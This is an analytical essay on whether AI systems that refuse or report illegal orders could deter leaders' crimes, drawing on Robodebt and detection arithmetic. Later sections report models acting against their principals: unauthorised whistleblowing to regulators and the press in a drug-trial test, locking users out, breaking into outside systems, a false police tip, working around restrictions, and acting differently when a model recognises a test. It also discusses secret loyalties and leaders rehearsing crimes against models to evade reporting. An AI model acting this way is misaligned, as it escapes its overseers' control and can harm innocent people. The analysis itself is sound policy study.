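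The most doubtful premise is that AI systems would be loyal to leaders. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, because governments and armies will face pressure to make the systems follow the law. But even leaders who never think of seizing power have everyday reasons to want obedient systems. Leaders also have real authority, so it is hard to specify exactly when a system should disobey them. In one imagined scenario, a military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. A war or a pandemic could also lead a government to deploy such systems in a hurry.

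### Losing refusal and losing disclosure

Someone who refuses an illegal order withholds their labour but doesn't necessarily disclose the order to outsiders. With human staff, a refusal often informs outsiders too, as it did when officials left their jobs over the order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor.

An AI system that refuses an instruction does not leave a vacant post for others to notice, and perhaps only the person who gave the instruction will know. That person can reword it or try another system. If a system refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a leader who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. By the same arithmetic, a leader who asks 20 employees, each with a 5% chance of reporting, has a 64% chance of being reported. Real attempts are not independent, since a system that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones,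 but the leader loses little by trying.

AI systems that refuse illegal orders would therefore restore one of the two checks. They could stop some crimes, but outsiders would not learn that a leader had attempted them.

### Twenty copies of one model

If twenty employees each have an independent 5% chance of reporting illegal conduct, the probability of detection is 64%. Twenty copies of one AI model with the same instructions and evidence may all respond the same way, which would cut that probability to 5% if each copy also has a 5% chance of reporting. The table varies the other assumptions but keeps the 5% chance for each person and model.

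| Who knows about the crime | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 20 people | 64% |
| 20 copies of one model | 5% |
| Four different models, with five copies of each | 19% |
| Three people, and AI systems that never report | 14% |
| Three people and 20 copies of one model | 19% |
| Three people and four different models | 30% |

The leader in the running example breaks the law when the chance of punishment is below 25%. Even if every report leads to punishment, only the cases in the first and last rows would deter this leader. Using several models helps about as much as keeping a few people, but in this example neither is enough on its own.

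Copies of a model do not always respond identically, because they may receive different documents and most models' output is partly random. If that randomness made each copy decide independently, the detection probability would return to 64%. But different models may behave alike because their developers trained them on similar material, and Davidson and colleagues point out that a varied AI workforce could still derive from a single underlying model. The 19% for four models is therefore probably too high.

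Even 5% may be too high, because a leader can rehearse a crime with an AI system. Asking an accountant "Would you report me?" reveals the plan, but a leader can run a model through the same situation in a closed test environment. If each run has a 5% chance of producing a report, 100 runs will produce at least one more than 99% of the time. The leader can then change the instructions or choose another model. Davidson and colleagues note that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it. However, rehearsals can mislead the leader if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

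### The people who remain

Even a heavily automated organisation needs some people, such as engineers, outside auditors and suppliers. They may be few, but some will know a great deal. An engineer who sets a billing system to ignore missing delivery notes knows more about the fraud than any one clerk would have. If three people each have a 10% chance of reporting because of what they know, the probability of detection is 27%, which is enough to deter the leader in the example. But a leader can choose three people more carefully than 20, and if each has only a 1% chance of reporting, the probability is 3%.

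Replacing the staff also attracts attention. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a president fills the executive branch with loyal AI systems even though the press protests and officials resign. People who have just lost their jobs have less to fear from speaking up, though they can describe only what happened before they left.

When AI systems replace staff, the victims of illegal conduct can still report it if they notice it. A public health programme may not notice false bills among millions of others, but people usually notice when a government demands money they do not owe. Their complaints may not stop the demands, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

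### Robodebt

Robodebt, which Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015, used a fixed calculation rather than AI. The department took each welfare recipient's annual income from tax office records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared this average with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the recipient had to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they couldn't, the department demanded repayment.

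Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. The calculation would average their income to $1,000 a fortnight and so create a debt. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

Officials warned about this before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many of the warnings. In November 2014 David Mason, at the separate Department of Social Services, wrote that averaging did not comply with the law, which required fortnightly assessment. Two of his colleagues objected in January 2015. One of them, Murray Kimber, said the plan would need new legislation.

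The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, then deliberately misled Kimber and another official who had objected, telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. A cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a paper that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and a staff help desk that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". A year later the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that the way they assessed income had not changed. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being misled, according to the Canberra Times. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

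By then the press had reported the complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about the government, had opened an inquiry. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the department, which had paused the system, restarted it. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after recipients had gone to court and the solicitor-general had advised that averaged tax data could not by itself prove an overpayment.

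A later government set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which referred six people to the anti-corruption commission. That commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in early 2015. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, partly because their key admissions to the commission would not be admissible in a criminal court. The New Daily (2024) reports that a separate inquiry found Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times, including by not responding sufficiently to whistleblower complaints.

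### What the Robodebt staff could and could not do

Many people working on Robodebt knew about its problems. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions claiming that frontline staff and their bosses knew the debts were illegal. But most of the warnings on record went to managers or other officials, and Taylor wrote that she had only ever raised concerns "in-house". In an agency like this, replacing the staff with AI would remove less deterrence than the fall from 64% to 5% suggests, because many of the reports were having no effect.

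Taylor could recognise the problem because she had done the work before automation. She told the royal commission that the old system had used averaging sparingly and directed staff to check discrepancies. An agency that used AI from the start might have nobody with that experience. Automation had also made refusal less effective, because an officer who would not average one person's income could not stop a system that applied the same rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

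The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison partly because it reasoned that, if he had suspected the cabinet paper was misleading, he would almost certainly have foreseen a high chance of discovery and serious political damage, and so would probably have spoken up. An experienced minister may be deterred in this way, but the same prospect did not deter Withnell, and the scheme ran for more than four years.

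Robodebt is weaker evidence about leaders who set out to commit a crime, because the anti-corruption commission distinguished serious maladministration from corruption and found no corrupt conduct by the minister or the head of the department. The case does show how an organisation can receive warnings about an automated system and fail to act on them, even when its leaders are not criminals.

### The Veterans Affairs tool

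An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had more success reporting a faulty AI tool, but lost his job. Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* that the employee joined in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department expected the tool to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour. He tested it and told his supervisor in March 2021 that its claimed benefits were not real. His analysis of 716,000 claims found that it slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

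The department approved his blog post about the problems, then brought the tool back in a new version with the same underlying classifier. He took the matter to the chief technology officer in May, and by July the department had withdrawn the tool. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending his contract. He left on 7 July with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

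In September 2026, a federal appeals court revived his whistleblower case, which the Merit Systems Protection Board had dismissed. The court held only that his allegations of gross mismanagement were detailed enough for the board to hear the case. Nobody has yet decided whether the department retaliated.

The Veterans Affairs employee got a result in about four months, whereas Taylor's warnings had no apparent effect. One likely reason is that the AI tool worked against the department's purpose by slowing decisions, while Robodebt's errors produced the savings the government wanted. People who work beside an automated system may therefore be good at exposing mistakes that embarrass a leader, but less able to stop wrongdoing that benefits the leader. The employee also had the skill to test the tool and access to the claims data, which few frontline workers have.

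### Who controls the records

Automated work can leave better evidence than human work. People usually give AI agents instructions in writing, and the organisation can store every instruction and action. Investigators can use other AI systems to search millions of entries for, say, invoices without deliveries. The analysis of 716,000 claims shows that one person can learn a lot from such data without a confession or a leaked memo.

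Conversations between people often leave no record. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme relied heavily on emails and briefs because there was so little direct evidence of what had happened. It also found that Human Services had paid the consultancy PwC for a report on the scheme that the department never received. The anti-corruption commission later asked PwC for any record of an instruction or decision not to finish the report. PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction or decision.

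But fuller records help only if the leader cannot control them. According to the royal commission's referral, Social Services gave the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice but withheld the instructions to the lawyer, which would have shown that the advice applied to the scheme as it operated. An executive who controls an AI system might delete its records, tell it to stop keeping them, or give it false information. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people by default and to be easier to fool. If the chief executive falsely tells the billing system that the equipment arrived, its records will show an ordinary invoice. The records will also contain the false statement, which could be used to convict the chief executive if somebody checks the warehouse.

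### Logs and outside audits

One remedy is a tamper-resistant log. An outside body could receive a copy of each instruction and action as it happens, so the organisation couldn't erase the record by deleting its own copy. The case for such logs as a deterrent is still theoretical.

When 20 people were informed and investigators found enough evidence 30% of the time, the chance of punishment was 19%. If a reliable log let investigators find enough evidence 90% of the time, that chance would rise to 58%. But if 20 identical copies of a model do the work and nobody reads the log unless one of them reports, the chance is still below 5%.

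Someone therefore has to inspect organisations without waiting for a tip. If an auditor inspects 30% of organisations at random and recognises the crime 90% of the time, the chance of punishment is 27% even if no insider reports, which is enough to deter the leader in the example. Human auditors could rarely read everything an organisation writes, but AI tools could make such inspections much cheaper.

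The royal commission recommended that the government consider giving an independent body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to expert scrutiny. Publishing Robodebt's rule in 2015 might have exposed the problem quickly, since a welfare lawyer could have seen what was wrong with dividing a year's income by 26. Publication would do less to expose a leader who secretly instructs an AI agent to commit a single crime.

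Auditors also need independence and the power to obtain documents for themselves. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on the "ineffectiveness" of four official checks, including the Ombudsman, none of which hindered the scheme. The royal commission proposed a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman and a stronger power to obtain information. In February 2026, the government told the anti-corruption commission that it had implemented both. A leader may still be able to remove the auditor. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that AI in government needs independent inspectors and legal backing, and notes that the Trump administration had dismissed inspectors general while expanding its use of AI.

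Technical skill also limits what outsiders can detect. Davidson and colleagues worry that a developer could give a system a secret loyalty that appears only when its controller needs it. Outsiders may be unable to find it if the developer's AI is far ahead of everyone else's. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced AI with several independent bodies and buying critical systems from more than one provider. Using several providers would also make it less likely that all of an organisation's systems respond to a crime in the same way.

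### A minimum number of informed people

The law could also require a certain number of people to understand and approve the most dangerous uses of AI, such as domestic surveillance or the use of force. Unlike a log, this would keep people in place who could both refuse and disclose. In the running example, six ordinary employees would be enough, but it would take 29 if the leader could fill the posts with loyalists. Letting someone else appoint a few of these people would therefore help more than adding more people chosen by the leader.

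The people who approve AI decisions also have to understand them. An official who signs off hundreds a day may know less about them than Taylor knew about her cases. The royal commission recommended that frontline staff have better ways to give feedback and that senior managers spend time in frontline roles. Both measures would help an honest leader find mistakes, but restraining a dishonest one would also require a way for informed staff to report outside the organisation.

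Human approval slows decisions and gives more people the chance to leak legitimate secrets, so a government would probably accept it only where the stakes are high. Davidson and colleagues propose a related rule that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the people they work for only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". In one of its scenarios, a team of AI agents kills an election candidate by hacking his self-driving campaign bus, then makes the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. A human soldier ordered to do this would have a duty to disobey.

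Under this proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, which assumes that someone who acts for another person must still obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI agent's refusal to break the law is especially valuable in government, where legal immunities often protect officials from being sued. When officials have little punishment to fear, preventing an illegal act matters more than detecting it afterwards.

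By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both included legal limits in the documents that guide their models' behaviour, though O'Keefe and colleagues could not say how well the models followed them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments trust AI agents with power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

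An AI agent also has to recognise an illegal order. O'Keefe and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so legal knowledge is unlikely to remain the main obstacle. The leader can also supply the facts and the legal advice, which is a harder problem. Wilson's department gave the Ombudsman a 2017 legal opinion that supported averaging, and the royal commission found that the opinion was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. An AI agent that trusted such an opinion might have sent out the debt notices. But an agent that overrode official legal advice whenever it disagreed would sometimes be wrong and could obstruct a lawful government.

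The law may also fit AI systems poorly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. It adds that an act that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when AI agents do it at great speed and scale. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could look for a functional equivalent of intent in the AI system. Intent is less of a problem when the crime is the leader's own, because prosecutors can examine the intent of the person who gave the order.

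Davidson and colleagues accept that leaders may try to remove any of these safeguards, but argue that one leader could not remove some of them, such as limits that a developer enforces through its own technology. They add that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards in place early could keep some from trying at all.

An AI system's refusal to follow illegal orders would deter leaders more if outsiders could see it. Suppose the system records each order it refuses in a log that an independent auditor reads. A leader who rewords an illegal order 20 times would then leave 20 pieces of evidence, and each new attempt would raise the risk of being caught.

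## AI systems that report wrongdoing

A log of refused orders deters a leader only if somebody outside the organisation reads it. An AI agent with an email account could contact the authorities itself, and some models have tried to do so in tests.

### The drug-trial test

In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document that describes a developer's tests of a model and their results. In one test, the model managed information for a simulated pharmaceutical company and had an email tool. A simulated user asked it a simple question. The model then found evidence, only loosely related to the question, that executives planned to hide 55 of the 142 serious adverse events (cases of harm to patients) in a drug trial and then destroy the original data.

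Before the user could step in, the model emailed the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica. It gave the figures, listed the supporting documents and warned that the company would destroy the data on 14 November, 11 days after the memo describing the plan. The model did not report the fraud internally first. An internal report would probably have failed, since the evidence included board minutes approving the fraud.

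The model's instructions had encouraged this kind of action by telling it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but less extreme behaviour with subtler instructions. When the model had access to a command line, it sometimes also locked users out of their systems.

Anthropic wrote that the model "frequently" took very bold action under such conditions. It also counted a wider class of behaviour, surprising and high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for, in 414 conversations where another AI model played the user, wrote the instructions and faked the tool results. Claude Opus 4 took such actions in 58 of them (14%), compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between 58 and 45 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between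 58 and 36 probably is not.

These figures could include many surprising actions other than whistleblowing, so they are not rates of whistleblowing. They also depend on the 207 starting instructions that Anthropic's staff wrote for the tests, a choice the company calls largely arbitrary. A model can report a crime only if the scenario contains one, so a list with more instructions involving fraud would have produced more reports.

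*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Agrawal and three co-authors, examined when models report misconduct. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, the study counted an attempt whenever a model messaged an official, the media or an internal authority about misconduct without the user's approval, or saved incriminating letters somewhere it was not supposed to. The rate of attempts varied widely between model families. Instructions to act morally raised it substantially, while more complicated tasks, extra tools and a detailed workflow lowered it. A real billing agent would usually have a complicated task and a detailed workflow, and the executive it might report can decide what goes into that workflow.

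### Why tests may not predict real behaviour

VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* describes the hostile reaction to the drug-trial result. Some of it followed a social media post by an Anthropic researcher, who said the model would contact the press or regulators about seriously immoral conduct. He deleted the post and explained that this had happened only when the model had unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* praises Anthropic for publishing the result and doubts that anyone had seen the behaviour outside research.

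Models have since become better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that influence a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test may be more willing to report a crime, because it thinks no real person will suffer if it is wrong, or less willing, because it expects its developer to disapprove.

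Testers also rely on AI to judge the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that if the judges are from the same family as the model they assess, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the judge in the Claude Opus 4 audits. If both models had the same mistaken idea of what counts as fraud, the judge might have approved of a false report.

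Anthropic's newer system cards assess behaviour more broadly. The company found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning behaviour. In September, however, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that its newest models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. None of these results measures how often a model would report a criminal employer.

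Tests of AI models can accidentally have real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. If the same error occurred in a whistleblowing test, a model could send a regulator a detailed account of a crime that researchers had invented.

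### A false tip to the police

A Claude model has sent the police a false tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

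This case shows how an AI system can make a false report without any evidence of a crime. It was not whistleblowing, since the model had no inside information and was not trying to expose anyone. The spam filter prevented harm here, but it might also catch a true report from an AI system.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action. The company judged that the cases it had found did little real harm. As Fortune notes, the report calls most of them forms of "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence would be a problem for any scheme that lets models report only through approved channels, because a persistent model might write to a newspaper if the compliance office ignored its report.

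### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to refuse to help with serious crimes, but not to report them to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets the model raise concerns in the conversation, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Claude may also use a reporting channel if someone with the proper authority has approved it. Otherwise, Anthropic wants Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option".

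Anthropic gives three reasons why Claude must not report wrongdoing without permission: its judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do a lot of damage, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports from an AI system. Anthropic accepts that a conscientious human professional might sometimes report in the same situation. In Claude's constitution, it also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Leaders who attempted this once needed the cooperation of other people, who might have refused in the same way.

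OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, took a similar position in its 2025 versions. It listed "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" among the goals a model must not adopt, and gave whistleblowing as an example. The same list included avoiding shutdown and accumulating resources. OpenAI's reason is that a model should pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions and the Model Spec. That reason would still apply if models' judgement improved, although the improvement could weaken Anthropic's case for the ban.

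People at the developer can still report wrongdoing. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat of serious violence to the police. Accounting fraud by a chief executive would not be such a threat.

A leader who reads these rules learns that a model may refuse to help with a crime but should not report it to anyone outside the organization. A model that follows them barely raises the chance of detection unless someone has set up a channel for its reports. Still, some leaders may doubt that the model will follow the rules, and may hesitate to explain an illegal plan to a system that has emailed regulators in tests.

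### The arithmetic of false alarms

Anthropic's worry about mistakes becomes more serious when a system monitors a large number of tasks. Suppose AI agents carry out one million tasks, 100 of which involve a serious crime, and a reporting system catches 90% of the crimes but wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent tasks. It would make 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its reports would be true.

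In general, if *b* is the share of tasks that involve a crime, *s* the share of crimes the system catches and *f* the share of innocent tasks it flags, then the share of reports that are true is

*bs*/(*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
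| Only 10 crimes in a million tasks | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| System wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| A second check keeps 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones | 81 | 50 | 62% |

False reports weaken deterrence mainly by using up investigators' time. If the authorities can investigate 200 reports and cannot tell which are true, they will catch about 17 of the 100 crimes in the original example. The leader in earlier sections is deterred only by a chance of punishment above 25%, and so would still commit the crime. With the second check, investigators receive only 131 reports, so they can investigate them all and catch 81 crimes. The second check therefore deters more crime, even though it discards nine true reports.

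The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. A copy of the model that wrote a report would tend to approve it. A human reviewer or a different model would help more, and so would evidence from another source, such as a delivery company's records.

Anthropic searched in two stages for more cases like its cybersecurity incidents. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The results of the first scan are not a false-alarm rate, because it checked for internet addresses rather than misconduct. They do show that AI can examine far more possible cases than human investigators could. Screening can also miss cases, as an earlier search did when it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained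 one of the four incidents.

Honest companies would have good reason to dislike the system in the example. A company that gave AI agents 10,000 innocent tasks a year could expect about ten false reports, each of which might lead to an investigation or a damaging news story. Human employees make fewer reports partly because they have so much to lose by reporting. Casey and Niblett's model predicts that people with only a rumour will report if they have nothing to lose, and an AI system has no career to lose. Its designers would have to replace that restraint with a demanding standard of evidence.

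### Reports through authorised channels

Slavkovik and colleagues accept that AI agents may have a duty to report severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them, but reject what they call "random snitching". They propose an institution that would monitor an organisation's conduct, receive and check reports, and protect whoever made them.

The institution first compares each recorded event with the rules that apply to it. An agent may then report a breach through an authorised channel: internal compliance (level 0), an independent auditor (level 1) or a regulator (level 2). Reports normally start with internal compliance, but urgent ones can skip it, and a case can move up a level if compliance fails to act within set limits.

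A disclosure counts as protected whistleblowing only if it passes several tests. It must breach a duty of secrecy, concern the organisation itself and use an authorised channel at the right level. The agent must have had privileged access to the information and must allege non-trivial wrongdoing. The claim must also make sense and not conflict with highly reliable evidence. If the disclosure passes, the institution replaces the reporter's name with a pseudonym, keeps the real name in a protected vault and records everyone who looks it up. If it fails, the institution treats it as unauthorised and can impose a penalty.

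For example, some website software asks visitors whether a company may collect their data, and studies have found that some sites collect it even when visitors refuse. Under the proposal, the software would first report the ignored refusal to the company. If nothing changed, it would alert an auditor, and eventually the users and a regulator.

Slavkovik and colleagues concede that their proposal is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing, because they think today's machines are not aware that their actions might be illegal. That view of machines seems out of date for language models, given the drug-trial test. The proposal also does not fit well with Jubb's definition of whistleblowing, which they quote, because their agents would have a duty to report and would usually report inside the company first.

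### A chief executive who controls the first channel

In the earlier example, a chief executive bills a public health programme for medical equipment that never arrived. An AI agent notices that the invoices have no matching deliveries and reports them to the compliance office, whose head reports to the chief executive. The office opens a case, finds nothing wrong and closes it within the time limit. Because the records show that the office acted, the case may never reach the auditor.

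The formal rules make this problem worse. Slavkovik and colleagues write that a case can move up when compliance fails to act, but their formula for a valid report allows an agent to contact the auditor or regulator only when the matter is urgent. Read strictly, a second report about an old billing fraud would be an unauthorised disclosure. Someone else would have to move the case up, and in this company that person might work for the chief executive.

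The chief executive could also defeat the check on evidence by forging a warehouse entry to show that the equipment arrived. If the institution regards warehouse records as highly reliable, it would reject the agent's true report and might penalise the agent for making it. The pseudonym would offer little protection, because only one system handles the billing and the chief executive would know which one to replace.

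Three changes would make the scheme harder to obstruct. The auditor could receive a copy of every report as soon as the agent makes it. Accusations against senior managers could skip internal compliance automatically, as urgent ones already do. An outside body could keep the case record and decide whether compliance had really acted. The second change would matter most in the drug-trial case, where the company had scheduled its data to be destroyed 11 days after the memo. If the auditor had waited the full 30 days that compliance is allowed for a response, it would have had nothing left to examine.

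It is also unclear which organisations the scheme covers. Slavkovik and colleagues first use "producer" for the developer of a system and "user" for those it serves, but later extend "producer" to an organisation that deploys one. They reserve whistleblowing for reports about the producer and treat disclosures about users as exceptions to privacy. A hospital that rents a billing agent from OpenAI could be a producer or a user. For the scheme to work as a deterrent, organisations like the hospital have to count as producers, since most leaders who might use AI to commit a crime will run organisations that deploy AI systems rather than develop them.

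### What AI reporting would add, and what it would cost

Reports from AI systems would be valuable because an agent that handles a company's invoices, contracts and email can connect documents that no single clerk would read. Fear of dismissal would not keep it silent, and neither would a share of the proceeds or threats against family.

A leader can try to avoid being reported by an AI system by giving it false documents or choosing a model that did not report wrongdoing in tests. A competitor could also try to trigger an investigation by emailing a company's AI agent forged papers that appear to show fraud. A human accountant might notice a name that does not belong in the department, or ask a colleague about the papers. In a test involving a drug trial, an AI model contacted the authorities without asking anyone whether the memo it had seen was real.

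If one developer's models report crimes and another's do not, a criminal will buy the second developer's. Many honest companies may do the same to avoid false accusations. Voluntary reporting by a single developer's models would therefore deter few criminal leaders unless they could not easily switch. A law requiring all developers to build in reporting would help, but leaders could still use models whose weights anyone can download and modify to remove it.

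Privacy is a strong argument against reporting in ordinary life. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. They favour a very high degree of privacy in the home. The argument is weaker for a large company's accounts, many of which it must already show to auditors and tax inspectors. Limiting reports to serious crimes that an organisation commits through its own records would avoid most of the intrusion.

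Governments also decide what counts as a crime, so a government that could make all AI systems report illegal acts could make them report banned protests or journalism. Where leaders control the authorities, AI reporting could expose human whistleblowers before they contact anyone else.

If staff think an AI system may report them, they will tell it less, and it will be less useful. The same distrust may lead executives to keep illegal work away from AI. They would then need people to do that work, and those people would be witnesses. AI reporting could therefore deter some crimes even if no system ever sends a report.

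Existing law does not clearly cover reports made by AI systems. The people who set up such a system might need compensation if they are dismissed over its reports. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether the EU directive protects an engineer who delegates reporting to a machine, and who is liable when the machine wrongly discloses a secret. Until courts or legislators settle these questions, an engineer who connects a billing agent to a regulator's inbox is taking a personal risk. A human reviewer who checks the evidence and signs the report would fit existing law better, because that person could claim protection, answer an investigator's questions and testify in court.

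### Which arrangement would deter an informed leader

Suppose the chief executive knows exactly how the reporting system works and will break the law if the chance of punishment is below 25%. The system recognises the fraud 90% of the time, and a true report to an independent recipient leads to punishment half the time. The table compares several arrangements under these assumptions.

| Arrangement | Chance of punishment |
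|---|---|
| The model refuses to help but never reports, and the leader finds another way | 0% |
| Reports go only to a compliance office that closes nine in ten of them | 5% |
| An independent auditor also receives every report | 45% |
| The same, but the leader hides enough that the system recognises the fraud only 30% of the time | 15% |
| The same, plus random audits with a 27% chance of leading to punishment | 38% |

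The third arrangement deters the leader only until the leader learns to deceive the system. The last one still works after that because auditors can visit the warehouse and see that the equipment is missing, even if the delivery record is false. The calculation assumes that the audits and the reports succeed or fail independently. If the same deception fooled both, the chance of detection would be lower.

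A more modest arrangement would bar models from reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative but require them to answer an authorised inspector truthfully. An inspector could ask an AI billing agent whether it had seen invoices without deliveries, then check the answer against other records. Because models would disclose information only when asked, this would avoid a constant stream of false alarms and protect the privacy of everyone outside the inspection. The deterrent effect would depend on how often inspectors came. If an agency inspected only 5% of companies a year, few leaders would worry, even if the models always answered truthfully.

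For the most serious crimes, a stronger design would have the AI system report automatically to a body the leader cannot control, with a second check before anyone opens an investigation. Anthropic's rules would already permit this, since Claude may use a reporting channel that someone with the right authority has approved. But in most companies the leader whom the channel is supposed to restrain holds that authority, so a law, a regulator or an independent board would have to require the channel.
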